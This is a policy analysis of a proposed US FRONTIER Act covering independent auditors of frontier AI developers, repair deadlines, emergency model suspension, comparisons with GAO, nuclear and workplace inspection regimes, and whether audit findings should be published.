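| 22 March | IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | IVO says it is not |
| 31 March | Developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report | Under Secretary learns that the IVO rejects the plan |
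| 1 September | IVO sends its next regular report | Many agents are still unmonitored |

These deadlines would stop a developer from ignoring a report for a year. But they are too short for most difficult repairs, so in March the IVO would usually be judging a plan rather than a finished repair.

The IVO sends its opinion only to the developer, which may take another nine days to pass it on to the Under Secretary. The developer could not lawfully leave the opinion out of its post-assessment report, since the bill provides fines for material omissions. Still, it would be simpler for the IVO to send the opinion to the Under Secretary as well.

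The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment before September, in June for example, to check whether the developer had made the recommended corrections. Since these assessments are optional, routine checks on serious findings would depend on the Under Secretary's staff and priorities.

The IVO would also have to report some changes between its regular reports. It might learn that the post-assessment report was no longer accurate, for example because the developer had abandoned its plan, that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, or that a recommended correction would no longer be enough. It would then have seven days to report this to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would have seven days to reply to the IVO, which would have another seven to judge the reply. The government would receive both the reply and the IVO's opinion within 21 days of the developer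 getting the new report.

An employee might know much earlier that a repair had stalled. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, but a broken promise to monitor agents would not count as one.

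### A duty to answer, but not to repair

The bill does not clearly require a developer to make the correction an IVO recommends. The developer in the example would have met every deadline by 31 March but could still leave half its agents unmonitored. The bill sets fines for failing to reply, obstructing access or misleading the government, but not for an inadequate correction. A developer that openly refused to make the correction would therefore face less legal risk than one that falsely promised to make it.

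The bill's drafters may have thought they had required developers to fix problems. One sentence extends the "corrective action obligations" in the section on IVOs to models that developers use internally, but nothing else in that section requires developers to take corrective action.

The Under Secretary might be able to create the duty by regulation. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong essay, lists these rules among the new official's responsibilities. However, the phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and supervising IVOs, so it could mean corrections by an IVO that is close to losing its licence. Even if the rules applied to developers, the bill does not list breaking them as a violation that leads to fines.

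Enforcing a developer's own published safety framework seems more promising. The developer must follow it, and the government can seek fines and a court order if it does not. But the government could enforce a commitment to monitor every agent only if the developer had included one in the framework, even if the IVO had found the lack of monitoring to be a serious weakness. The Under Secretary could perhaps solve this by using the power to set minimum requirements for frameworks to make every developer commit to carrying out an IVO's corrections. Developers would probably challenge such a rule in court, so it would be safer for Congress to write the duty into the bill.

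States could not easily fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning audits for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. ARI warns that the clause would take effect immediately, while the market for private assessors would take years to set up. Illinois could therefore lose its compulsory audits before any IVO had written a report. States would still control which AI systems their own governments buy, so they might refuse to buy from a developer that had not fixed its faults.

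King, who supports the bill, considers it a strength that the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent. This would keep officials out of technical decisions they may not understand. But it would also let a developer reject a specialist's advice on any serious weakness that was not yet an emergency. ARI similarly objects that the developer would decide whether to release a high-risk model.

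If every IVO recommendation were binding, a private firm would control another company's engineering, and an IVO afraid of losing its licence might demand too much. A better rule would let the developer propose a different repair and require the Under Secretary to settle any dispute within a fixed time. The developer would then have to carry out whichever repair the Under Secretary chose or face a daily fine.

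The White House accord contains the promise to repair that the bill lacks, but no penalty for breaking it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for an internal team to check that staff fix the problems they identify, and a board committee to ensure that this happens. None of the dates that Stan lists is a deadline for repairs. A determined board could still dismiss a manager who ignored an auditor. But if the directors themselves preferred to launch a product on time, the government could not use the accord to overrule them.

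### Stopping a model in an emergency

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, but would not have to. This power would cover every frontier developer, but only the very large ones would have an IVO required to report such risks.

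The process would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the order could take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer. It would last at most 45 days.

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would need to issue a final order, with a written finding and reasons, before the provisional one lapsed. If the developer asked for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took all 30 days to decide, only five days would remain before the provisional order lapsed. If it lapsed without a final order, the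 department could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could challenge it in federal court, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. A company that violated an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years, which might deter an executive whose company could easily afford the penalties.

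The Secretary could also restrict only part of a model's use. In the example, an order could allow the developer to use only monitored agents, which would have much the same effect as making the IVO's correction compulsory. If a corrective action would end the emergency, any order would have to describe it, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk was no longer imminent.

The bill leaves unclear how serious a fault would have to be before the Secretary could act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only the possibility of a catastrophe, so an official could argue that any model with a serious unrepaired weakness already presents one. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean more than that. If courts accepted the developer's reading, the Secretary could do little about a weakness that might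 cause a disaster next year.

The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan also says that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill explicitly applies this ban to the president. This would protect developers from conflicting orders, but the emergency system would depend on one political appointee being willing to act.

### What worked in other fields

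The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and cannot force them to accept its recommendations. Four years after the GAO makes its recommendations, agencies have usually implemented between 70% and 80% of them. The GAO publishes the status of each recommendation, and agencies have to tell Congress in writing how they are responding. Congress also controls their budgets, so agencies have good reason not to ignore recommendations that legislators care about.

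The GAO's figure does not prove that its audits caused all these changes. The GAO does the counting itself, there is no comparison group, and its auditors may avoid recommending things that an agency would certainly refuse. Four years is also a long time for an AI developer, which might replace its models several times in that time.

International nuclear safety reviews have had similar success. At a government's invitation, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to a nuclear power plant for about three weeks to examine how safely its staff operate it. A smaller team usually returns about 18 months later and rates progress on each issue the first team found as resolved, satisfactory or insufficient. Follow-up teams have typically rated more than 90% of issues as resolved or satisfactory. The agency can't fine a plant, but managers know that specialists from other plants will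 come back and ask about each issue. However, "satisfactory" progress includes unfinished repairs, and governments that invite inspectors are probably more willing to act on their advice than those that don't.

Evidence from California is stronger because it measures harm and has a proper comparison group. The state's workplace safety agency randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

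Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs, sales or the companies' chances of survival. Inspectors could order repairs and issue fines, and they also gave managers a reason to think about safety. The study can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that fines alone would have worked.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator. Extra visits roughly doubled how often inspectors came to a randomly chosen half of the plants. The inspectors found more violations, but these plants complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution hardly changed.

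The regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters, and inspectors found few of them on the extra, randomly assigned visits. A plant that was moderately over the limit could receive another warning and carry on. The researchers estimated that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, because officials directed them at the plants they suspected were dirtiest.

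This helps explain why the earlier Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors had better results. Honest audits exposed the plants the regulator was prepared to punish, while the 2018 experiment mainly produced more evidence of violations the regulator was inclined to tolerate.

California and Gujarat differ in many ways, so any explanation for the different results is uncertain. A plausible one is that ordinary violations had consequences in California. An employer with an unguarded machine could be fined and given a deadline to fix it, even if nobody had been injured. The GAO and the nuclear reviewers lack such powers, but they keep following up on each finding, and someone with influence over the audited body can see its response.

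By this standard, the FRONTIER Act is strong on follow-up but weak on consequences for ordinary faults. IVOs would return at least twice a year and have to say whether the developer's plans were adequate. But the power to suspend a model, like the Gujarat regulator's harshest penalties, applies only to extreme cases. A developer with a serious but not imminent problem might respond to an IVO's report much as moderately polluting factories in Gujarat responded to further warnings.

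The Gujarat results also suggest that the Under Secretary should direct most extra assessments to developers that have missed repairs or had recent incidents, but still assign a few at random, since officials may not know which developers to suspect.

### Publication or confidentiality

Publishing an audit's findings lets people whom neither the government nor the developer controls respond to them. A bank choosing between two models can ask one supplier why its model failed an assessment. Other developers can check their own systems for the faults the audit found, and researchers may notice that a planned repair will not work. Publication also makes it harder for a government to ignore a problem at a company it favours.

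But a detailed report can help an attacker before the developer has repaired the fault. In the example, the developer would have to publish its report by 31 March, and a thief could learn from it which agents the developer's plan left unmonitored until autumn or later. The bill therefore allows redactions to protect, among other things, cybersecurity, public safety and a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". "Risk-prevention mechanisms" could cover nearly any finding about a safeguard, so how much the published report revealed would depend largely on how strictly the Under Secretary reviewed redactions.

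Publicity can also make people less candid. An engineer who expects to read her words in a newspaper may not tell an auditor that her team skipped a test. American aviation deals with this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The reports help others learn from mistakes that officials might never have discovered.

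This is a good reason to protect employees' names and interview notes, but a weaker reason to hide an audit's conclusions. An IVO would have a legal right to see records and question staff, so it would depend less on the company's goodwill than a voluntary reporting system does. The security argument also weakens with time. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. AI developers may need longer for some flaws, since a model can remain vulnerable to variations of an attack after they block the original. They could disclose that the problem exists but keep the attack method secret for longer.

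If the aim is to get faults repaired, the bill would make the wrong documents public. The developer would have to publish the IVO's original report. It would not have to publish its own reply, the IVO's opinion of that reply, or the extra reports that an IVO writes when circumstances change. Readers could therefore learn about a weakness and have no way of knowing whether the developer had agreed to fix it. They probably could not get the unpublished documents from the government either, because the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from freedom-of-information requests.

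A short public record of each serious finding would give an attacker little help. For the unmonitored agents, it could include the date of the report, describe the problem as a serious weakness in internal monitoring, and state that the IVO considered the developer's plan inadequate. The IVO could update the entry after testing the repair and publish the technical details once they were no longer dangerous.
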